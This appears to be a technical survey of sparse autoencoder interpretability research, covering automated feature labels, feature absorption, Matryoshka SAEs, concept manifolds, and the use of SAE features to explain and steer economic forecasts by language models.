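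A feature can also score low because a language model wrote or applied its description badly. Cunningham and colleagues note that GPT-4 sometimes missed patterns that depend on the previous or next token. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score can mislead too, because the predicting model may succeed through its own skill at spotting patterns. Some researchers use the easier task of judging whether a passage would make the feature fire at all, but this still relies on a language model's judgement. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores can be similar for SAEs trained on models with random weights and SAEs trained on ordinary trained models.

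The SmolLM2 feature descriptions have no scores. GPT5-mini was given only the 16 strongest examples of each feature, which Lamsiyah and colleagues would count as weak evidence for a description. They ask for predictions on new passages, including some where the feature should not fire. For stronger evidence, they also want tests on near misses and a check that the description doesn't fit similar features equally well.

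Some of the SmolLM2 descriptions seem to be wrong. The prompt marked each active token with double angle brackets, and several descriptions treat these brackets as part of the text. According to one, the feature responds to interface and command tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Marcílio-Jr and Eler list such placeholder markers among the concepts they discovered, but GPT5-mini was probably describing the prompt. Testing the descriptions on new text without the brackets would have exposed the error.

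### What weak activations mean

Naming a feature from its strongest examples can mislead, because a name that fits them perfectly may not fit the weaker ones. When the Arabic feature's activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script, but only 25% are when it is barely active.

The top examples are also a tiny sample. Marcílio-Jr and Eler ran SmolLM2 on 1.7 million sentences. A feature that fired in one sentence per thousand would be active in 1,700 of them, so its name would come from the top 1%. In such a sample, many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to have a single meaning, so Bricken and colleagues drew examples from the whole range of activations for their ratings. They found that strong activations fitted the hypothesis better than weak ones.

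Weak activations change the one-layer model's predictions little, because a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. Most of the Arabic feature's total activation also comes from Arabic text. But a detector that counted every activation of this feature would be wrong about roughly one in five of the tokens it flagged. Counting only activations above 5 would eliminate nearly all of these false alarms, but it would miss the Arabic tokens on which the feature fires weakly.

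Bricken and colleagues suggest that the direction an SAE learns for a feature may differ slightly from the one the model uses. The feature would then respond weakly to other things represented along its direction, and these weak activations would be noise that a better SAE might remove. Weak activations could also be a sign that the feature has a second meaning, and its top examples don't show which explanation is right.

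### What makes a feature fire and what it does

A feature can be described by what activates it or by how it affects the model's output, and the two descriptions can differ. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in Pythia that activates on apostrophes. When they removed it, the token whose score fell most was "s", as in "let's". The two descriptions are easy to reconcile here because "s" often follows an apostrophe.

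Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for each feature's triggers and effects in the weights, without running any text through the model. They compared the feature's encoder weights with every token's embedding to find which tokens should switch it on. They compared its decoder direction with the matrix that produces the model's output scores to find which next tokens it should make more likely. A feature passed if its top ten tokens were alike in spelling and in embedding, and if it strongly favoured a few tokens over the rest. One feature that passed, in Gemma-2-9B, favours "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

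When features were judged by their effects on the output, 24.0% passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B, averaged over layers. The other three quarters may still be meaningful. Liu and Deng set each of the three cut-offs at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features fail each part of the test by design. A feature for legal writing could also fail, because the words it makes more likely need not resemble one another.

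In Llama-3.1-8B, the pass rate for effects was almost zero in the first layers and over half in the last layer. The pass rate for triggers was very high in the first layers and close to zero after the first third of the model. Early features thus seem to specialise in recognising tokens and late ones in predicting them, so a description based only on triggers would leave out the main role of many late features. Gemma-2 does not show this division, partly because it uses the same matrix for embeddings and output scores.

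Liu and Deng then took each feature that had passed, ran the model on the text that activated it most strongly, and removed the feature during the run. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than removing a similar feature that had failed. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the features that had failed. Some difference was expected because they had selected the features for having weights that favour particular tokens, but the test confirms that the features also affect token scores when the model runs.

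Other features mainly affect attention. Some change what a token attends to in the next layer, and others make a token more likely to attract attention from later tokens. Removing a feature of the first kind typically changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature did. For the second kind, the change was typically 9 to 37 times as large. These features can fire on text with an obvious theme without making any particular next token more likely.

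A feature's effect can also change from one text to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction each time.

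They did this for two groups of features. The first was involved in recalling which country a city is in. The second was active almost every time the model performed tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that followed the same random sequence earlier. The table counts a feature in the second group once for each task it was selected for.

| Features | Number tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Opposite or separate directions | No clear pattern |
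|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 12 | 6,620 |
| Country, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 11 | 718 |
| Country, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 3 | 1,211 |
| Prompt-dependent tasks, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 233 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 country features (0.2%) had one consistent effect. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. For the prompt-dependent tasks, almost no features had effects with any simple pattern.

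The features in the second group still affected the model's performance. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of words, and the model had to find one of these sets among other words and give its label. Removing nine features from the TopK SAE together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. It makes sense that the features' effects vary, because a feature that helps with copying has to contribute to "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. No single set of output tokens can therefore describe what it does.

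These results are compatible with the clearer ones. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction at layer 12, and only the amount varies. Later layers process that change together with the rest of the text, so the effect can vary from text to text. The one-layer model has no later layers, which helps explain why its features had such clear effects. Liu and Deng tested each feature on a single prompt and a single token, so their results don't show whether the effect would be the same on other prompts or tokens.

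Hoang and colleagues' test is also strict. It compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so a country feature whose removal reliably makes "France" less likely could still fail if its effects on other tokens varied. They excluded a further 8,750 country features that had too few usable contexts, and they studied only one layer of one model. The effects on other tokens do matter for steering, though. A feature that fires on France may detect France well, but someone who turns it up has to check what else changes on each kind of prompt.

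## When one concept is spread over several sparse features

Researchers who name a sparse feature from the text that activates it can see whether it fires on the right words, but not which words it misses. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for these misses in hundreds of SAEs, using features for a word's first letter. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" often failed to fire on particular S words, because the information about S was in other features.

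### The first-letter task

The main model was Gemma-2-2B, which is good at naming the first letter of tokens of any length. Each prompt contained worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unanswered one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues took the residual stream vector at the word in question ("dog" in this example). As a reference for the SAE, they trained a linear probe for each letter on the vectors from 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. If the S probe correctly identifies a test word as starting with S, the vector contains that letter in linear form, so the information was available to the SAE.

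The researchers then ran the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, on the same kind of vectors. For each letter, they picked the feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores, and features from smaller dictionaries generally did better than those from larger ones.

Precision and recall depended on L0, the average number of active features per token. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0.

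### The feature that misses "short"

In one layer 3 SAE, feature 6510 fires on words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Feature 1085 fires instead, and it responds only to variants of "short", such as "SHORT".

Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short", feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally would, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

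To test whether this affects the model's output, Chanin and colleagues removed features one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". They measured the score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other 25. Removing feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. When they removed the S component from feature 1085's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model does use the S direction for "short", and the gap is in how the SAE represents it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role and the general feature stops firing in those cases.

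An invented example shows how absorption affects precision and recall. Suppose 25 of 100 test tokens begin with S. The S feature fires on 22 tokens, 20 of them correctly. It misses "short", "small", "school", "said" and "state", each of which has a separate feature that fires only on that token.

| Detector | Tokens it fires on | S words among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 25 | 24 | 96% | 96% |
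| S feature | 22 | 20 | 91% | 80% |
| S feature or any of the five word features | 27 | 25 | 93% | 100% |

Someone who looks only at the S feature's firings will find that 20 out of 22 are correct but won't see the five misses. Combining the six features solves the problem, but this requires knowing which features to combine, and the examples that activate the "school" feature suggest schools rather than the letter S.

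### Why training favours absorption

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. Suppose the model's vector is s for most S words and s + w for "short". An SAE with one feature for each direction rebuilds "short" by activating both features at 1, so the total activation is 2.

If the second feature's direction changes to s + w and the S feature's encoder weights change to s − w, the S feature still fires at 1 on other S words. On "short", its score is (s − w)·(s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays off and the second feature rebuilds the vector alone. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the total activation on "short" has fallen from 2 to 1, which lowers the loss.

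Chanin and colleagues prove that the same holds for partial absorption. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the average total activation is

p(2 − δ) + q

where p is the share of vectors that contain "short" and q is the share with other S words. This falls as δ rises, and the reconstruction stays perfect, so training favours full absorption. The proof lets the second direction grow longer than one, which standard SAEs do not allow. With a direction of length one, the "short" feature would have to fire at √2, or about 1.41. That is still less than 2, so the conclusion holds, although the saving is smaller.

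They also trained small SAEs on made-up data with four directions. The SAE recovered all four when the directions occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Absorption also appeared in a TopK-style SAE, which has no penalty on total activation, because using one feature instead of two allows another feature to be active.

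Absorption can occur even if the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. When this happened in 5% of cases, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both concepts. We should therefore expect some absorption wherever a common concept usually accompanies a rarer one, as colour does red.

### Counting split features and absorbed words

A concept can also be divided between features without leaving gaps. In one layer 0 SAE, one feature fires on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. Chanin and colleagues don't consider it much of a problem, since both features are easy to find and understand.

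They detected splitting with k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that can use only k features. They first trained a probe on all the features with a penalty on large weights, then trained a new probe on only the k features with the largest weights. They counted an extra feature as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, a second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01.

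To measure absorption, they looked for words that the probe recognised but on which all of a letter's split features were silent. They then estimated the effect of removing each of the other features. A word counted as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is

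absorbed words / words the probe recognises

In the invented example, the probe recognises 24 S words. If these include all five that the S feature misses, and four of the five pass the test, the rate is 4/24, or 17%. The fifth might fail because two features share the information about its first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. The measured rate is probably too low, because the test ignores cases in which the main feature fires weakly or several features together encode the first letter. The test also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the first-letter information to the end of the prompt, so removing features at the word itself has little effect.

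Absorption also makes features less useful for changing the model's output. In another experiment, the researchers turned off the feature for a word's first letter and turned on the feature for a different letter. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain some of these failures, because turning off a feature that is already inactive leaves the original letter in place.

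### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption is less of a problem in small dictionaries, which have no room for a separate feature for every common word. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had a feature of its own. But small dictionaries leave out many rarer concepts, so shrinking the dictionary is not a good solution.

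A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. The version for Gemma-2-2B has five sizes. Its first 2,048 features are trained to reconstruct the vector on their own, as are the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the five squared errors.

This discourages absorption. Suppose, for example, that the first group contains the S feature but not the "short" feature. The vector for "short" is s + w. If the S feature fires at 1, the first group leaves out only w, so its squared error is 1. If the S feature doesn't fire, the group leaves out both directions and the error is 2. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1, absorption lowers the full dictionary's penalty by at most 0.1 but adds 1 to the first group's error, so it now increases the total loss.

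Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAE with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number for each vector. Both had 65,536 features and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss of two percentage points is small next to the drop in absorption. Training took about 50% longer. At a higher L0, the Matryoshka reconstruction preserved the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK did. However, when the researchers gave the full dictionary's error more weight in a smaller training run, predictions improved but absorption got worse, so there seems to be a trade-off between the two.

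In Matryoshka SAEs, features for rarer concepts may still have gaps. If a general feature and its special cases are all in the last group, no smaller dictionary includes the general feature without the special cases, so the nested design does not discourage absorption. First letters are a favourable test for this design because they are common enough to be useful in the early groups.

### Absorption across seven designs

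Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka. They replaced the original absorption rate with a score that also counts partial and shared absorption. For each word, they calculated how much of the letter's direction comes from its main features (M) and how much from other features (A):

absorption score = A / (A + M)

In one case from the made-up data, the strength of the general direction varied slightly. When both directions had strength 1, the specific feature in Chanin and colleagues' SAE fired at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22. These numbers imply that the specific feature supplied about 0.78 of the general direction, which gives a score of 0.78. The original measure would have given zero because the general feature still fired.

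The new score works at every layer because it needs no ablation, but for the same reason it does not show that the model uses the absorbed information. With the published settings, it also counts every other feature that makes a positive contribution, however small. Some of these contributions will be chance overlaps between directions, so the score probably overstates absorption, whereas the original rate understates it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting at most three features, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe. It also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

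In Gemma-2-2B, absorption increased with dictionary size in all the designs, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption decreased as L0 rose. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores overall, though they often lost their lead on the benchmark's tests when L0 was above 200. When L0 was below 100, their reconstructions ranked fifth of the seven designs at preserving the model's predictions. Results for absorption and other tests based on labelled concepts differed substantially in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents these concepts less well.

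An SAE can have a low absorption score and still be poor in other respects. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) leaves absorption out of its audit because the score measures one specific failure rather than overall quality. Hardly any of the Matryoshka features in Hoang and colleagues' study had one consistent effect on the output, so a feature can cover its concept well and still be hard to use for steering.

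### Why one feature cannot represent a circle

A word either starts with S or it doesn't, but many concepts vary continuously. Hue changes gradually from red through orange to yellow and eventually back to red. A character's position in a line of text can take dozens of values. One feature could represent this position by firing more strongly towards the end of the line, provided the model stores position along a straight direction. Hue is harder to represent with one feature because it forms a circle.

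Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius one, centred on zero. A feature that points towards Monday gets a score of 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The other four days get negative scores, which ReLU turns into zero. Tuesday and Sunday therefore get the same score, as do Wednesday and Friday. A different direction can break some of these ties, but the score will still rise through part of the week and fall through the rest.

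An SAE needs at least three features, rather than two, to represent every point on the circle, because its activations can't be negative. If one feature pointed towards Monday and the others 120° to either side, the SAE would represent Tuesday with activations of 1.07 and 0.90, a total of almost 2. With a separate feature for each day, it would need only one activation of 1. So the sparsity penalty favours seven specific features over three that cover the whole circle. The seven would be easy to name, but you couldn't tell from the name "Tuesday" that the model places Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday.

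### Curved representations in Llama

Researchers call such curves and curved surfaces manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for them at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they filled a template with different values and plotted the model's activations along the few directions of greatest variation. The days of the week formed a circle, as they do in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue varied around the bowl and lightness varied along another dimension. The paper also cites studies from 2025 that found periodic concepts on circles and open-ended numbers along lines.

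The texts for each plot differed mainly in one concept, so that concept was bound to dominate the plot. The result is therefore consistent with the weak overall alignment between Llama's activations and colour space.

The researchers also moved the activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly and predictably. This is weak evidence that the model uses the curve, because a network's outputs usually change smoothly when its activations do. Answers that passed through the right intermediate values, such as orange on the way from red to yellow, would be stronger evidence.

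### How SAEs divide a curve

Bhalla and colleagues say an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features can rebuild all of it. The group should have no more features than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different parts of the manifold. In the clearest form, which they call shattering, the parts hardly overlap. In dilution, many overlapping features are active at once and no small group is enough.

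The first test used made-up data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features per vector. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with many more, they diluted them. An SAE can capture a curve in principle, but the right number of active features (L0) depends on the data, and in a real model nobody knows it in advance.

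For Llama, they trained SAEs of five designs, including TopK and Matryoshka, with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, as dilution predicts. If the SAEs had captured the manifolds, it would have stopped improving once the two numbers matched.

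Individual features responded to limited, overlapping parts of each manifold. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some features that fired on one year in every ten and others that carried information about the decade. The first kind may respond more to a year's last digit than to its place in history, so features that cover the same concept can reflect different properties of it.

Spreading a concept over several features also makes steering difficult. In the week example, adding one unit of the Tuesday direction to a Monday vector gives a vector that points halfway between the two days but is about 1.8 times as long, so it no longer lies on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single features often works badly.

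### Finding the features that belong together

If a concept is spread over several features, researchers need a way to find the whole group. Grouping features by similar direction is unreliable, since features for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features fire together. They used the Ising model from physics, which gives each pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each fires and for the other features. Strong negative couplings also help identify a group, because features that cover separate parts of a curve rarely fire on the same token.

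Researchers compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often features fire together separated the three groups most clearly, but cosine similarity between directions did not. The sample was small, and the researchers had used labels to choose the features.

Without using labels, the method then found groups of features in a BatchTopK SAE for colours, temperature and political bias, and an unexpected group for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing, which obscures which features fire together. They would prefer a method that learns curves and surfaces directly over one that learns single directions and leaves researchers to assemble them.

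## Economic ideas: sparse features used to explain forecasts

Ideas such as inflation risk or optimism have no exact label to check a feature against. The sentence "Rents are rising faster than wages" could be classed under inflation, housing or the labour market, and whoever names the feature has to decide. An economic explanation of a model's forecast therefore depends on which concepts the researchers listed and which texts they chose to represent each one.

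In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) used sparse features to explain economic forecasts by Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model. They used a Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features at layer 20. They have since revised the paper heavily, and the two versions name the features in opposite ways.

### Starting from features or from concepts

The first version used labels from Neuronpedia, a public website where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 name features based on the examples that activate them most strongly. Those examples come from general text, so the labels can be misleading when the input is news. Many features labelled as being about programming actually responded to punctuation, which is common in code.

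The revision starts from a list of 46 topics, such as monetary policy, leverage and risk aversion. GPT wrote short phrases that a financial journalist might use about each topic, and Chen and colleagues recorded every feature's average activation on them. For each feature, they subtracted its average over all topics, set negative values to zero and converted the rest into shares. They then multiplied each share by the feature's activation on that topic. Here is an invented example with four topics:

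| | Monetary policy | Yield curve | Unemployment | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Amount above the overall average of 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers assigned this feature to monetary policy, its highest-scoring topic. They dropped features spread over too many topics, then kept the highest-scoring features for each topic until these made up 80% of the topic's total score. This left 7,278 features, about 6% of the dictionary.

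The limit on how widely a feature can spread across topics is loose. It uses entropy, scaled from 0 for a feature that belongs to one topic to 1 for a feature spread evenly over all 46, with a cut-off of 0.6. A feature shared equally by nine topics has an entropy of 0.57, so it passes and is named after only one of them. The scores also compare economic topics only with each other. A feature that fires whenever someone leaves a job, a country or a football club might be labelled "unemployment" because none of the phrases were about football.

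To check the labels, Chen and colleagues strongly activated each topic's top three features, one at a time, while the model completed a fixed prompt. The most frequent words in the completions matched the label for nearly every topic. This test is their main reply to doubts about the labels, and it is useful because the labelling didn't rely on the model's output. But it covers at most 138 of the 7,278 features, the highest-scoring ones. It also shows which words a feature promotes, but not how often a feature labelled "unemployment" activates on news unrelated to jobs. Measuring that would require new, independently labelled news text.

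### Dividing a forecast among concepts

Chen and colleagues had the model read news articles and forecast 14 economic variables, including the S&P 500 share index, employment and the interest rate on top-rated bonds. To work out which concepts a forecast depended on, they combined each feature's activation with a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the feature's activation changes. If p is the probability of an answer and f is the activation, the feature's contribution is

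f × ∂p/∂f

Suppose the model gives "increase" a probability of 0.60. A feature with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.02 contributes 0.08, and one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of −0.003 contributes −0.03. A topic's contribution is the sum of the contributions of all the features assigned to it. This method takes much less computation than removing thousands of features one at a time, because a single backward pass through the model gives all the gradients.

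The leading topics differed between the 14 variables even though the articles were the same, so the method detects something about the question. The model's monthly forecasts for the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2021 also correlated with the expectations of individual investors in a survey. The correlation was similar to the 0.35 that an earlier study found for GPT-3.5.

A gradient describes only small changes, though. Suppose one feature alone raises the probability of an answer from 0.50 to 0.998 by adding 6 to its log-odds. At 0.998, a further increase in the log-odds barely changes the probability, so the formula gives the feature a contribution of about 0.015, even though removing it would lower the probability by about 0.50. Features can also be redundant, in which case each one looks unimportant while the others are active. Ablating the most important topics, and a few that seem unimportant,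 would show how reliable the estimates are.

The "brain scans" in the title are maps of activation and don't use gradients. For an article about the bank BNY Mellon losing a client, passive investing accounted for 12% of the activation shown when the question was about the S&P 500, and human resources accounted for 15% when it was about employment. These figures exclude activation that is typical of the question and activation that the article produces regardless of the question. They also cover only the 7,278 selected features, so a scan can't show that the model's activity was mostly about something other than economics. Chen and colleagues say that activation doesn't establish an effect on the answer and that they chose the articles as illustrations. They also warn against reading anything into the neat grouping of topics on the map, because the topic labels helped determine each feature's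 position.

### Turning concepts up and down

In the first version, the researchers asked the model to divide $100 between US Treasuries and an S&P 500 index fund while steering it with one of three features. The table gives the average amount the model put in the index fund over 100 runs.

| Feature | Suppressed (−100) | Unchanged | Strengthened (+100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial risk | $47.50 | $38.45 | $29.55 |
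| Financial performance | $27.20 | $38.45 | $54.95 |
| Wealth and success | $29.15 | $38.45 | $50.25 |

All three features changed the allocation in the expected direction, but this doesn't show that the first one represents risk aversion. To an economist, risk aversion is how much expected return someone would give up to avoid uncertainty. The prompt described Treasuries as "low risk and low return", so a feature that only drew the model towards the words "low risk" could have had the same effect. The other two features also moved the allocation further than the risk feature did. A better test is a choice between certain outcomes, which risk aversion shouldn't affect, and the revision includes such choices. It would also help to give the payoffs and their probabilities as numbers, without the word "risk".

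The revision also compares steering with telling the model to be more risk-averse. Instructions changed its choices abruptly, as they did with GPT-5.5, while steering changed them gradually. This contrast comes partly from how Chen and colleagues set the steering strength. Suppose the model chooses the safe option with probability 0.4. A strength of 50% aims halfway from there to certainty, at 0.7. This means raising the log-odds by 1.25, which takes 25 units of steering if each unit adds 0.05. Equal steps in strength are therefore designed to give roughly equal steps in probability, whereas the written instructions were not calibrated this way. The same method would add more units of an unrelated feature with a smaller effect, aiming for the same probability. The gradual response is convenient for simulations, but it is poor evidence that the feature is labelled correctly.

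Chen and colleagues also conclude that the model is too optimistic and that steering can correct this. The model classified 64.5% of company news items as positive for the stock. Suppressing a feature for positive sentiment lowered this to 56.0%, and strengthening the feature raised it to 77.2%. The researchers then simulated buying stocks with positive news and betting against those with negative news. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns vary, was 3.87 without steering and between 4.07 and 4.28 at the three levels of suppression.

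Results improved at all three suppression strengths, so the improvement is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of strength. But suppressing the optimism feature also makes the model answer "negative" more often, and requiring a higher probability before counting an item as positive would do the same. Without comparing the two methods, we can't tell whether suppression helps more than a stricter threshold would.

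### Many groups of features predict the same returns

The first version also used features to predict returns directly. Chen and colleagues ran the model on Reuters news about US companies from 2015 to 2024, selected the 5,000 features most useful for predicting whether a stock would rise the next day, and fitted a logistic regression to them. Buying the fifth of stocks with the best predictions and betting against the worst fifth gave a Sharpe ratio of 5.51, compared with 4.91 for an existing method based on the model's last-layer activations. Using only five features gave a ratio of 3.34. The 5,000-feature predictions were right only 51.55% of the time, and the existing method's 51.27%, but a small advantage adds up over thousands of stocks.

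The researchers then sorted the 5,000 features into 17 groups by the similarity of their labels. They tested each group alone and also measured how much the Sharpe ratio fell when they removed that group.

| Group | Features | Sharpe ratio alone | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 240 | 3.81 | 0.54 |
| Technical analysis | 431 | 4.82 | 0.41 |
| Dates and times | 71 | 1.27 | 0.41 |
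| Corporate finance | 164 | 5.14 | 0.38 |
| Scientific jargon | 226 | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Punctuation and symbols | 762 | 4.65 | 0.07 |

They conclude that a small set of sentiment-like features explains most of the signal. Removing the sentiment features lowered the Sharpe ratio the most, but it was still 4.97, higher than the last-layer method's. Used alone, the scientific jargon features did much better than the sentiment features, even though there were slightly fewer of them. So other features would have explained the forecasts about as well. Testing random groups of the same size would show whether the group names matter.

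Chen and colleagues attribute the punctuation result to attention, which brings information from the rest of the sentence to the full stop, so a feature that fires there can fire differently for good and bad news. That is plausible, but it means the label describes where the feature fires, not the information that makes it useful.

The name "technical analysis" is harder to defend. In finance, the term means forecasting prices from past prices and trading volumes. None of the 20 labels closest to the centres of this group's two clusters mentions prices or trading. They include "forms", "review" and "conditions requirements decision making". The paper's abstract lists technical analysis among the concepts behind the forecasts, but the name is the researchers' interpretation of a group of vague labels.

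The model may also have learned what happened from its training text, which probably covers much of the period. Chen and colleagues reply that small models retain little about individual stocks and that both methods use the same model. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether a feature for a company's name carries information about the news or about the company's later history.

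### Choosing features first and explaining them afterwards

In *SAE-FiRE*, Zhang, Liu and Du (2025) predicted earnings surprises, which occur when a company's profits differ from analysts' forecasts. They used transcripts of the calls in which executives discuss results with analysts to predict the next quarter's surprise. They left out small surprises, trained on 6,147 calls from 2012 and 2013, and tested on 1,389 from late 2014.

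They added up each feature's activations over the whole transcript, up to 20,000 tokens, and ranked the features in two ways. One was an F-test, which compares the gap between the averages for positive and negative surprises with the variation within each group. The other trained many small decision trees and measured how much each feature improved their predictions. The tree-based ranking worked better. A logistic regression then used only the top features.

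| Input | Classifier | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, last-layer vector | Logistic regression | 76.1% | 0.628 |
| Gemma-2-2B, last-layer vector | MLP | 77.0% | 0.634 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all 16,000 features | MLP | 77.4% | 0.642 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all 16,000 features | Boosted trees | 78.2% | 0.621 |
| Gemma-2-2B, top 1,500 features | Logistic regression | 79.3% | 0.657 |
| Gemma-2-9B, top 4,500 features | Logistic regression | 80.1% | 0.668 |

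AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive surprise gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. An accuracy near 80% with such a modest AUC suggests that one outcome is much more common and that the classifiers mostly predict it. None of the baselines always predicts the more common outcome, and one that did might be nearly as accurate. For Gemma-2-2B, the lead over the most accurate baseline is 1.1 percentage points, or about 15 transcripts. The lead may be even smaller if Zhang and colleagues chose the number of features by its test score, which is unclear from their description of the procedure.

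Zhang and colleagues looked up the five most important features for each model on Neuronpedia. Three of the ten have labels about money or economics: wealth and monetary values, the economic impact of regulations, and supply. The others include urban environments, political processes, inventions in the United States, conditional phrases, and measurements in a scientific context. Zhang and colleagues say that all of these are relevant to discussions of finance and corporate earnings, but companies discuss so many topics that almost any list of features would count as relevant.

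This is a general problem with selecting features by how well they predict and naming them afterwards. If none of the 16,000 features were related to earnings, a test at the 1% level would still select about 160. Each would have a label, and a reader could probably think of reasons why several mattered. Testing on later transcripts guards against false claims about accuracy, but it doesn't test those reasons. For example, the "urban environments" feature could mark property companies and restaurant chains, which may simply have had a good year. Adding up activations also gives long calls higher totals. Before explaining the features, one would want to know whether the same ones rank highest in other years, and whether they still predict surprises among companies in the same industry with calls of similar length.

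### An economic mechanism or its vocabulary

Even a stable feature with an accurate label may track only how people write about the economy. Chen and colleagues' revised study of stock returns used Reuters alerts averaging 86 characters, and features assigned to unemployment and gross domestic product were among the ten best predictors. The model seems unlikely to infer how national unemployment affects a company's share price from so short an alert. The features may respond to words such as "cuts" and "growth", which also appear in news about a single firm.

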